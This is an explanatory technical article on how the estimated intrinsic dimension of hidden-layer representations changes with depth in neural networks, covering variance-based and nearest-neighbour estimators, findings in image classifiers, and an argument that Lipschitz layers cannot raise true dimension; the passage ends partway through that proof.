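# How the dimension of hidden representations changes with depth in neural networks, and whether it tracks generalisation

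## What it means for a representation to have a dimension

A deep neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and together they form that layer's representation of the input. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds a score for each category. The layers in between are hidden layers, and training alone determines what their numbers should be.

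A layer with 4,096 units has a width of 4,096. It represents each input as a list of 4,096 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in space. A thousand photographs give a cloud of a thousand points. The cloud may stretch along a few directions and be almost flat in all the others, or it may follow a thin curved sheet. The dimension of a representation is, loosely, the number of independent directions in which the cloud spreads. Researchers study how that number changes from the first layer to the last, and whether it is related to how well the network performs on new inputs.

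In an influential paper, *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found that the estimated dimension usually rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones across a range of image classifiers. They also found that networks with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer make fewer mistakes on test images. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that such estimates do not track the true intrinsic dimension. Part of the difficulty is that "dimension" can refer to half a dozen quantities, some of which can rise while others fall.

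### Which points

Measuring the dimension of a cloud requires first choosing the points in it. Ansuini and colleagues used two kinds of cloud. To trace dimension through the layers, they estimated it for clouds of 500 images from a single category and averaged the results over seven categories. To compare networks by test accuracy, they pooled about 2,000 images from all the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single-category cloud reflects how images from that category differ from each other at that layer, while a pooled cloud also includes the differences between categories.

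In the same layer, the cloud of points for one class can have a very different dimension from the pooled cloud for all classes. Suppose a layer mapped every image of a class to a single point, and the points for 1,000 classes were all equally far from one another. Each class's cloud would then have no spread, while the pooled cloud would spread equally in 999 directions. Training approaches something like this state, which is called neural collapse.

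In language models, researchers must also choose which vectors make up the cloud. A text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token has its own vector at every layer, so a single text yields a cloud. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured two clouds: the token vectors within one prompt, and a set with one averaged vector for each of many prompts. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used only the last token's vector from each of 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens. They chose the last token because, in the models they studied, a token's vector can draw only on that token and those before it, so only the last one carries information about the whole sequence. If the token vectors within each text moved closer together while different texts stayed apart,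 the within-text dimension would drop but the between-text dimension would not.

### Measures built on variance

One family of measures uses the variance of the cloud along different axes. If the N representations are the rows of a matrix Z, with each column shifted to have mean zero, principal component analysis finds perpendicular axes along which the points' coordinates are uncorrelated. The variance along the i-th axis is λᵢ, an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The singular values σᵢ of Z give the same information, since σᵢ² is proportional to λᵢ. Each measure in the family reduces the list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, to one number.

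The rank is the number of eigenvalues above zero. It cannot exceed the width of the layer, nor N − 1 for N centred points. It is nearly useless for describing real activations, because a direction with very little variance counts as much as one with a great deal. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spectrum of D equal eigenvalues, where adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank to D + 1.

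The participation ratio avoids the jump. It is the square of the summed eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

A cloud with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a participation ratio (PR) of 3.2, which is the square of their sum (8² = 64) divided by the sum of their squares (16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20). Del Giudice (2020) explains measures of this type as an equivalent number of perpendicular directions with equal variance, so the five unequal directions here are equivalent to 3.2 equal ones. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) also lists a reading in terms of probability. If you pick an axis at random twice, each time with probability equal to its share of the total variance, the probability of picking the same axis both times is 1/PR, or 0.3125 in this example.

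Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, came to the problem from signal processing, where engineers wanted a version of the rank that varies smoothly, so that numerical methods could minimise it. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

Entropy is zero when one share is 1 and greatest when all shares are equal, so the effective rank ranges from 1 to the rank. In the example, the singular values are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 : 1 : 1, so one share is 1/3, the other four are 1/6 each, and the effective rank is 4.76.

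Matrix entropy, the quantity at the centre of *Layer by Layer*, uses squared singular values instead. With qᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ, its usual form is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ. The shares in the example become one half and four times one eighth, the entropy is log 4, and its exponential is exactly 4. Skean and colleagues also define a general version with an adjustable order α:

S(α) = log(Σ qᵢᵅ) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1 this becomes the ordinary entropy; at α = 2 its exponential is the participation ratio.

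The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, or Σλᵢ / λ₁. For the example it is 8/4 = 2. Its main appeal is that it is easy to compute. The blog post *Matrix Effective Rank* points out that the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so only the largest singular value takes much computation.

The measures differ mainly in how much weight they give to small eigenvalues. The last column of the table adds 400 eigenvalues of 0.01 each to the example, which together account for a third of the total variance.

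| Measure | Formula | Eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | With the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of λᵢ above 0 | 5 | 405 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 4.76 | 331 |
| Exponential of matrix entropy | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), qᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ | 4 | 35 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ₁ | 2 | 3 |

The values descend in this order for any spectrum, with ties when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, but they can change in opposite directions. If the tail appears and the leading eigenvalue grows from 4 to 10, the participation ratio falls from 3.2 to 3.1 while the effective rank rises from under 5 to over 300. Dimension can therefore rise between two layers by one measure and fall by another on the same activations. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike the outputs of language models are,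 reports both measures and also attributes their disagreements to entropy's greater sensitivity to the tail.

The names of these measures are also unreliable. *Differential Functionalism* uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio. *Layer by Layer* cites Roy and Vetterli for the effective rank and states as a theorem that it never exceeds the exponential of matrix entropy. Under Roy and Vetterli's definition, applied to Z, the effective rank is never smaller than that exponential (4.76 against 4, for example). This is because matrix entropy uses the squared singular values, and squaring makes the shares more unequal, which lowers the entropy. Applying Roy and Vetterli's formula to the covariance matrix instead gives the exponential of matrix entropy exactly.

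One practical choice that shifts all of these numbers is whether to centre the data by subtracting the mean. Suppose the cloud with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a mean of squared length 40, in a direction perpendicular to the other five. If the mean is not subtracted, that direction adds an eigenvalue of 40, and the participation ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.4 although the shape of the cloud is the same. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* centres its data for this reason. *Layer by Layer* defines matrix entropy without centring, so a low value there can mean that the cloud is narrow or only that it is far from the origin.

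The other choice is the size of the sample. Chun and colleagues show that, for large samples and under some regularity assumptions, the participation ratio of a sample of P inputs and Q neurons follows

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

If the true dimension is 100, a sample of 200 inputs and 1,000 neurons gives an estimate of 62.5. Comparisons between layers should therefore use the same number of inputs for each, though the estimate will still fall further below the true value for the layer with the larger true dimension. The bias arises because the usual formula multiplies some activations by themselves when it should multiply independent ones. Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by averaging only over combinations of distinct inputs and distinct neurons. They also give a variant for when all the neurons are available, as is normal in an artificial network.

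### Measures built on neighbours

Measures based on variance do not detect whether the cloud is curved. A second family of measures uses distances between neighbouring points to estimate the pointwise dimension, called the true dimension here. It is defined using the share of the data inside a ball of radius r around a point. If the data lie on a curve, halving a small radius halves the share. On a surface, it reduces the share to a quarter, and in a d-dimensional region the share shrinks in proportion to rᵈ. The true dimension at the point is the limit of log(share) / log(r) as r goes to zero. Smoothly bending or stretching the data does not change it.

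A finite sample contains no arbitrarily small distances, so researchers cannot take the limit and have to estimate the dimension. Most work on neural networks has used the TwoNN estimator, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). TwoNN uses the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. The estimate depends only on the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ at each point.

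The distribution of this ratio follows from a simple argument about volumes. Assume that the density of the data is constant within distance r₂ of the point. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio μ exceeds some number m exactly when the nearest neighbour lies closer than r₂/m, that is, inside a smaller ball that takes up a fraction (1/m)ᵈ of the larger one. Therefore

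P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

which is a Pareto law with exponent d. On a plane the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for one point in four; in ten dimensions, for one point in 1,024.

Facco and colleagues derive the law in a slightly longer way that shows why it does not depend on the density of the data. Let c be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The ball out to the first neighbour has volume c·r₁ᵈ, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has volume c·(r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ). These volumes are independent draws from an exponential distribution whose rate is the density of the data. A higher density scales both down by the same factor, so the distribution of R, the shell's volume divided by the ball's, does not depend on the density. R has probability density 1/(1 + R)². Since R = μᵈ − 1, a change of variable shows that μ has probability density d·μ⁻ᵈ⁻¹.

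If F(μ) is the fraction of points with a ratio below μ, the law implies that −log(1 − F(μ)) = d·log μ. The procedure computes μ for every point, sorts the values, reads F off the sorted list, plots −log(1 − F) against log μ and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimated intrinsic dimension. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can tilt the line. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with very heavy tails, the full fit gave 6.05 and the trimmed one 22.16. On the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, both gave 2.01. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) estimates the dimension without fitting a line, as (n − 1) / Σ log μᵢ for n points.

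An older estimator uses more neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, fix a number k and write Tⱼ for the distance from a point x to its j-th neighbour. Given Tₖ, the k − 1 closer neighbours are scattered evenly through the ball of that radius, and by the volume argument each log(Tₖ/Tⱼ), in random order, is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. Averaging these logarithms and inverting the average gives the estimate at x, usually called the MLE:

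d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1

Using more neighbours makes the estimate steadier but requires assuming constant density over a wider region. Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all points and over values of k from 10 to 20. Later users mostly follow a comment by MacKay and Ghahramani and average the inverses 1/d(x), then invert the average, as the likelihood of the whole sample implies. With k = 2, this version of the MLE amounts to TwoNN.

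Estimates based on very short distances are also sensitive to noise. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points on a spiral in three-dimensional space, so that a single variable fixed all three coordinates, and then added small random disturbances. TwoNN gave a dimension of 2.99 rather than 1, because the points do fill three dimensions at distances smaller than the disturbances. Facco and colleagues had seen the same effect on a plane with faint noise in 20 other directions. Using all 50,000 points, they got an estimate above 2, but random subsets of about 1,000 points, whose neighbours lie farther apart, gave 2. They advise thinning the data step by step and looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays level.

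Gride, the estimator that Denti and colleagues proposed, reaches larger distances without throwing points away. It takes the ratio of the distance to neighbour number 2k to the distance to neighbour number k. Under the same assumption of constant density, this ratio has the density

f(μ) = d·(μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / [B(k, k)·μ^(d(2k − 1) + 1)]

where B is the beta function, a standard normalising constant. For k = 1 the formula reduces to the TwoNN law. For larger k no closed formula for the estimate is known, so a computer searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. Cheng and colleagues repeat the calculation for a series of values of k and pick one where the estimate is stable. They did this by eye, which leaves some room for judgement, though they report that their results hold up under changes of scale.

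*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) proposes another estimator in this family, the average of −log log μ over the points, where μ is a ratio of distances. Because log μ is a random quantity divided by d, −log log μ contains d only as an added term, log d. As Schulte and Rügamer stress, TwoNN, the MLE and Gride all estimate the pointwise dimension, though they may differ on a finite sample, and all of them underestimate it when it is high.

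### One curve, two answers

A closed curve separates the two families cleanly. Let t run once around a circle and give each t the point

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt)

A single number, t, fixes the position of a point on the curve, so the curve's true dimension is 1 for every k. When t is spread evenly, the 2k coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2. All 2k eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are therefore equal, so the participation ratio, rank, effective rank and stable rank are all 2k. With k = 50, the curve has dimension 1 in the sense that a single variable generates it, and dimension 100 in the sense that it varies equally in 100 directions.

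An estimator recovers the curve's dimension of 1 only if the sample is dense enough. Two points on this curve are close together only if their values of t differ by much less than 1/k. For k = 50, a few thousand points are enough for a point's nearest neighbours in the sample to be its neighbours along the curve. With only 50 points, nearly all distances are about the same, and TwoNN would give a high dimension.

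The participation ratio can also be lower than the neighbour-based estimate. Levina and Bickel simulated a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud in which every pair of coordinates has the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the participation ratio is 2.5, but the cloud is still five-dimensional around each point. The MLE, which is neighbour-based, stayed near 5 until the correlation came very close to 1. A participation ratio below the neighbour-based estimate thus suggests a cloud with a few long axes and several short ones, while one above it suggests curvature or too small a sample.

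Real networks show the first pattern strongly. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate a dimension of about 18, whereas accounting for 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components. To check that the low estimate was not an artefact of TwoNN, they ran it on artificial Gaussian data with the same covariances as the real activations. The resulting estimate was about a hundred times larger and kept growing with the number of points. The low estimate for the real activations therefore reflects structure that covariances do not capture, most plausibly curvature.

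Papers use the words "global" and "local" differently. Chun and colleagues call the participation ratio a global dimension and TwoNN a local one, since TwoNN depends only on small neighbourhoods. Ansuini and colleagues call TwoNN a global estimator, because it gives one number for the entire cloud of points.

### What dimension is supposed to predict

Claims that dimension tracks performance refer to at least four kinds of performance. Generalisation is performance on unseen data from the same source as the training data. Transfer is performance on a new task, with the network's representations as input. For example, Cheng and colleagues train a linear classifier on a frozen layer of a language model to recognise favourable film reviews. Out-of-distribution performance is performance on data from a different source than the training data, or from an altered version of the same source, such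 as arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. Adversarial robustness is performance on inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause an error.

Generalisation can also refer to the generalisation error, which Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, define as the gap between the average loss on the training data and the expected loss on new data. A network with 60% accuracy on both has no gap in accuracy, but it is still worse than one with 99% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data. A quantity that predicts the gap may therefore fail to predict accuracy on new data.

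### Other objects with a dimension

The same estimators apply to raw data. Levina and Bickel analysed 698 images of an artificial face, each with 64 × 64 pixels, in which only the lighting and the vertical and horizontal orientation varied. The MLE gave a dimension of 4.3, whereas counting the conditions that varied suggests 3. The dimension of the raw data is the starting point of a dimension profile, the curve of dimension against depth, and is the same for every network that receives the images unaltered.

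Work on "intrinsic dimension" in machine learning often measures how many adjustable parameters a network needs to learn a task, rather than the dimension of its representations. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Gemma-3 4B on school mathematics problems while restricting how many parameters could change, and recorded the smallest number that reached a set accuracy on the training problems. About 1.5 million parameters were enough when the worked solutions were short programs that a computer then ran, compared with 5.2 billion when the training data gave answers without reasoning. Lower numbers were associated with better performance on new problems, both of the same type and of altered types. Because the calculation doesn't use activations, the result neither supports nor undermines a claim about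 the dimension of representations.

Birdal and colleagues study another object, the path that the weights trace during training. Each training step gives one point in a space with as many coordinates as the network has weights, and the path through these points can be jagged enough to have a fractional dimension, like a coastline. Under technical assumptions, they prove an upper bound on the generalisation error that grows with the square root of that dimension. This result is separate from the findings on hidden layers, although the two are sometimes presented as versions of one result. A network can follow a simple path to its final weights and still spread its inputs over hundreds of directions, and the theorem does not limit how many.

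## The rise and fall of estimated dimension in image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues began with a small test on VGG-16, a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and every few layers a pooling step shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each patch. They took a copy trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layers to recognise 40 computer-generated objects, each in 36 views. The TwoNN estimate for all 1,440 images rose at the first pooling layer and fell at every later checkpoint. At the fourth pooling layer, which has about 100,000 units, the estimate was about 19.

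The main measurement covered 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet (the eight-layer network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition), eight versions of VGG with 11 to 19 layers, and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes it possible to train very deep networks. The seven single-category clouds came from images of koalas, one type of butterfly and five breeds of dog. The researchers measured dimension only at the pooling layers, the fully connected layers near the output and the ends of ResNet blocks, so the profiles have no values in between. At each of these points, they ran TwoNN on five random subsets of 450 images from each cloud and averaged the results.

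The VGG and ResNet profiles nearly coincide when plotted against relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. In both, the estimated dimension climbs to between 100 and 120 at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4 and then declines to around ten at the output. AlexNet has the same fall but a smaller rise. Ansuini and colleagues also found the early rise within single categories for AlexNet, as did Schulte and Rügamer for ResNet-34.

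Ansuini and colleagues explain the value at the output by reasoning that, if each dimension carries one yes-or-no distinction, a network needs at least ten dimensions to separate 1,000 categories, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This explanation fits the measurement poorly because it concerns differences between categories, while each estimate uses images from a single category. The output value may also be somewhat higher than ten. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, applied Gride to the outputs of ResNet-152 for 895 categories with 1,300 images each. The estimates averaged 19 and ranged from 13 to 29.

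### How high the peak is

The figure of 100 to 120 is much less certain than the shape of the profile. TwoNN underestimates high dimensions, and Ansuini and colleagues advise reading any value above about 20 as a lower bound. In the test with 40 objects, their estimates stayed stable over a wide range of sample sizes. Doimo repeated the ResNet-152 profile with more data, pooling 90,000 images from 300 categories, and again found a rise and a fall, with the maximum at layer 34. But the estimates shrank as the neighbourhoods grew, especially where they were high, so the layers near the peak seem to lack the plateau that Facco and colleagues look for.

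A reviewer of Ansuini and colleagues' paper anticipated the difficulty in 2019. The reviewer argued that real objects can vary continuously in endless ways, so the dimension of a category may be infinite in principle, and any finite estimate depends on the noise and the number of images.

Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, repeated the measurement on AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. They took three samples of 500 images from each of seven ImageNet categories and ran three estimators on the same activations: TwoNN, the MLE and their own new estimator. All three estimates rose and then fell in every network. Their TwoNN values for AlexNet, which closely match those from 2019, were 30 at the input, 69, 65 and 39 at the three pooling layers, and 28, 22 and 17 at the three fully connected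 layers, the last of which is the output.

The new estimator compares the data with simulated balls of known dimension. It uses the ratios of neighbour distances and the angles between the directions from a point to its neighbours, which vary less around their mean as the dimension grows. One version matches both the mean and the spread of the angles, and a second matches only the spread. The second version's estimate peaks at between 115 and 248, depending on the network, while the first version gives between 17 and 37 for the same activations. In AlexNet, the first version gives 17 at the layer where the second peaks and 22 at the output, so it doesn't show the fall in dimension.

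There is good reason to trust the second version more. When Huang and colleagues simulated data of dimension 70 in which the points differed in overall scale, much as photographs differ in contrast, the first version gave 23 and the second gave 67. For some networks, though, even the second version's peaks are well above TwoNN's. The peak can also move. In AlexNet it is at the first pooling layer with TwoNN and at the second with the new estimator. The rise and fall is therefore well replicated for these networks, but nobody has a reliable value for the peak's height.

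### Controls for width, variance and training

Ansuini and colleagues rule out the greater width of early layers as the explanation for the rise, because the estimate kept growing after the width had begun to shrink. VGG-16 receives 150,528 pixel values and has 802,816 activations at its first pooling layer, but the width then halves at each of the next three pooling layers.

They also ran the same analysis on an untrained VGG-16 with random weights and found that the estimate barely changed with depth. They explain that a layer of random weights acts roughly like a rotation, which preserves the distances between points and so keeps the estimate at the low value found for the raw pixels. Compared with this baseline, training had raised the estimate substantially in the intermediate layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. They saw both changes develop as they trained another VGG-16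 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

Principal component analysis, a linear method, did not show this difference between trained and untrained networks. Ansuini and colleagues had counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and they extended the count to the other layers. The counts were again one to two orders of magnitude larger than the TwoNN estimates, but their profile across layers looked much the same in trained and untrained networks. However, the count cannot exceed 499 for a cloud of 500 images, so in layers with hundreds of thousands of units it may reflect the number of images as much as the network.

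### Two smaller networks, step by step

In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) found a similar profile in two smaller networks. One was a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel grey images of clothing, which reached 91% accuracy on test images. The other was a ResNet for CIFAR-10, which reached 88%. They measured the dimension for each class separately and averaged over the ten classes.

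Because estimates can depend on scale, they used two estimators. The local one uses nearest-neighbour distances, following Facco and colleagues. The global one links every point to its 20 nearest neighbours and defines the distance between two points as the length of the shortest path along these links. Its estimate is the dimension of the sphere whose point-to-point distances are distributed most like these path lengths around their most common value. Both estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. They were on the order of ten, in layers with up to 25,088 units.

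Recanatesi and colleagues also examined the operations within each layer. Each layer in these networks multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The ReLUs raised the estimated dimension by a factor of 1.16 on average, with a spread of 0.19 across networks and classes. This effect is small, and the spread extends below 1, but ten such increases with nothing to offset them would multiply the estimate by more than four. Most of the decrease in dimension came from the multiplication by weights, although the early convolutional layers tended to raise the estimate.

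The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which cannot raise the true dimension of a cloud. But it folds the cloud wherever a coordinate changes sign, and with a sparse sample, an estimator can count these folds as extra directions. This may explain the factor of 1.16.

Doubling the number of units in every layer of the Fashion-MNIST network raised its accuracy by 2.1% but changed the dimensions only slightly. The dimensions also rose little when the ResNet learned CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten. Recanatesi and colleagues conclude that training leads to a dimension suited to the task, and they attribute the downward pressure on dimension to random noise in the weight updates.

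They compared networks before and after training. By the local estimator, training slightly raised the dimension in the early layers and clearly lowered it in the final ones in both networks, which agrees with Ansuini and colleagues' results. But the local dimension of the untrained ResNet increased through almost all of its layers instead of staying flat. Doimo found a third pattern in an untrained ResNet-152, where the Gride estimate dropped from 45 to 18 after the first convolution. The flat profile is therefore specific to the untrained VGG-16 networks that Ansuini and colleagues examined, and their argument about rotations does not apply to random weights in general.

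The global estimator behaved like the local one in the Fashion-MNIST network, but not in the ResNet. There, training raised the global dimension at every layer, including the last, and it rose and then fell with depth both before and after training. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that the untrained ResNet responds mostly to fine local detail, and that only training spreads this information across the whole cloud. They note in support that the local and global estimates differed widely before training and were nearly equal after it.

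Doimo's ResNet-152 trained for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, and most of the rise in estimated dimension was in place after the first 8 to 13. After that, the first 10 to 30 layers hardly changed, while the estimates in the layers nearer the output slowly declined. Since the two parts of the profile develop on different schedules, they may well have different causes.

### Brightness as a cause of the rise

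Ansuini and colleagues propose that the estimated dimension rises because the early layers discard irrelevant features. Photographs differ a great deal in brightness and contrast, which are almost no help in telling whether a picture contains a koala. If a few such features dominate the distances between images, the raw pixel data are spread mostly along a few directions and their estimated dimension is low. Once the early layers remove these features, the many smaller differences between images determine which points are neighbours, and the estimate goes up.

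They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. A small convolutional network trained on these images had shown no initial rise, which made it possible to try to create one. They added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels:

xᵢ* = xᵢ + λξᵢ

Here xᵢ is the list of pixel values of image i, ξᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and λ is 100. This stretches the cloud of images along the direction in which all pixels brighten together. The estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of digits correctly, and the estimated dimension now rose with depth before it fell.

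The estimate drops because the stretch is so large. If two images differ by 0.01 in ξ, the stretch moves them apart by 1 in each of the 784 pixels, a distance of 28. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is the distance between an entirely black image and an entirely white one. In the sample of 2,000 images that Ansuini and colleagues used, only about 40 would lie within 0.01 of any given value of ξ. An image's nearest neighbours must come from this small group, however different the digits look, and the distances to them depend heavily on ξ.

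A single convolutional layer can undo the disturbance. If a filter's weights sum to zero, a constant added to every pixel cancels out, and the filter's output is the same as for the original image. The next layer then receives a cloud of points in which neighbours again represent similar digits.

The random brightness is an independent source of variation, so adding it cannot lower the true dimension of the data. The estimate therefore fell from 13 to 3 because the sample was limited, and at least part of its recovery inside the network has the same cause. The experiment shows that one strong, irrelevant feature is enough to give a profile a rise it would otherwise lack. Ansuini and colleagues did not directly test whether natural variation in brightness and contrast does the same in networks trained on photographs.

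Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a study of their estimator. They rescaled raw images to the same contrast and estimated the dimension again, without using a network. With the version of the estimator that ignores the mean angle, the estimate rose from 45 to 70 for ImageNet koalas and from 59 to 104 for butterflies. Differences in contrast therefore seem to lower the estimate for ImageNet pixels, as the proposal requires. The new estimates are still below the peaks of 115 to 248 that a closely related version of the estimator gave inside the networks, so something else probably contributes.

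Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also show an early rise, but it is harder to explain by contrast. The same rescaling left the estimate for birds at 34 and raised the one for cats only from 33 to 35. Other irrelevant features, such as background colour, could explain the rise, but no one has removed them one at a time to test this.

### Other architectures and other images

The small MNIST network is the clearest exception to the rise. The simplicity of its images could explain this, though the network's size may matter too. In *Pre-processing and Compression*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) trained three VGGs and three ResNets, all larger than that network, to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. On average, the estimated dimension peaked almost halfway through these networks, at a relative depth of 0.47.

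Schulte and Rügamer report that the early rise also occurs in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all the patches at every layer. The fall towards the output depends on what the network learns to do. Doimo examined Image GPT, a family of transformers that OpenAI trained without labels to predict an image pixel by pixel. In the smallest model, with 24 blocks of layers, the estimate rose and fell once. In the largest, with 48 blocks, it peaked near block 12, fell to a dimension of about 24 in the middle of the network, and peaked again at 28 near block 41. The first peak was fully formed about a quarter of the way through training, and the second formed during the rest.

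In all three sizes of Image GPT, the estimated dimension at the output was close to that at the input. This is reasonable because an image generator has to restore the detail of a realistic image, while a classifier can discard everything except the category. Doimo hypothesises that the large model forms abstract features in its middle layers and uses the later layers to refine the image.

Konz and Mazurowski asked whether medical images give the same profile as natural ones. They trained six networks on two-category tasks drawn from four sets of natural images and seven of medical scans, with 1,750 training images per task. They estimated dimension on the training set, using the MLE with 20 neighbours. The table gives averages over the six networks.

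| Images | Peak estimate | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 39 | 0.65 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 26 | 0.77 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-ray | 34 | 0.40 |
| Knee X-ray | 26 | 0.65 |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0.23 |
| Brain MRI | 21 | 0.40 |
| Bone and joint X-ray | 21 | 0.40 |
| Brain CT | 17 | 0.33 |
| Prostate MRI | 6 | 0.05 |

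The peak comes at an average depth of 0.57 for the natural images and 0.35 for the medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski infer that medical diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which a network can extract in fewer layers.

The individual rows give this reading little support. ImageNet peaks at 0.40, as do three of the medical sets, and knee X-rays peak as late as CIFAR-10. Without the prostate scans, whose estimate is highest almost at the start, the medical average is also 0.40. The three natural sets that peak later than ImageNet all consist of images 28 or 32 pixels wide, which Konz and Mazurowski enlarged to 224 pixels to fit the networks. The enlarged images have no fine detail, so the first filters have little to detect, and this alone could delay the peak. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of image size from the effect of subject matter.

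A stronger finding is that, across the 11 sets, the height of the peak correlates closely with the estimated dimension of the raw images (r = 0.89) and is roughly twice as large. The correlation stayed between 0.81 and 0.91 when training used smaller sets of 500 to 1,500 images. The simplest interpretation is that images that vary in more ways at the input also do so inside the network. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because the same estimator, with the same biases, produced both numbers.

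The peak heights are hard to compare with earlier ones. ImageNet peaks at 39 in Konz and Mazurowski's measurements and at 100 to 120 in Ansuini and colleagues', although the architectures are similar and some are identical. The two studies differ in the estimator, the number of neighbours, the mix of categories and the amount of training. Even within Konz and Mazurowski's experiments, going from 500 training images to 1,750 raised the average peak from 22 to 29 for natural images and from 17 to 21 for medical ones. Because they measured each network on its own training set, the increase could come from better-trained networks or simply from using more points to estimate the dimension.

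## Whether the early rise is a real increase in dimension

Schulte and Rügamer argue that images do not vary in more independent ways in the middle of a convolutional network than at the input. Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, and it can stretch the distances between points only by a limited factor. A map with this property cannot raise the true dimension. They point out that the usual estimators converge to the true dimension as the sample grows. If the estimates rise with depth, they are therefore not following the true dimension, and their bias is too inconsistent to make comparisons between layers reliable.

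### The argument

In symbols, the true dimension at a point x is

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r → 0

where μ(B(x, r)) is the probability, or share of the data, inside the ball of radius r around x. Schulte and Rügamer show that TwoNN and the MLE converge to this number if the data have a continuous density near x and the neighbourhoods shrink to nothing as the sample grows.

A map f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for every pair of inputs a and b,

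‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L·‖a − b‖

The smallest such L for multiplication by a weight matrix is the matrix's largest singular value. For a ReLU it is 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Pooling, normalisation and the additions in a ResNet also have finite constants. The constant for a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so the whole network is Lipschitz, though its constant may be very large.

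The proof that such a map cannot raise the true dimension takes a few lines. Let y = f(x), and let ν be the distribution of the points after the layer. Every point within a distance ρ of x ends up within Lρ of y, so the second ball holds at least as much probability as the first: ν(B(y, Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)). Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lρ), which is negative when ρ is small enough, reverses the inequality:

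log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L)

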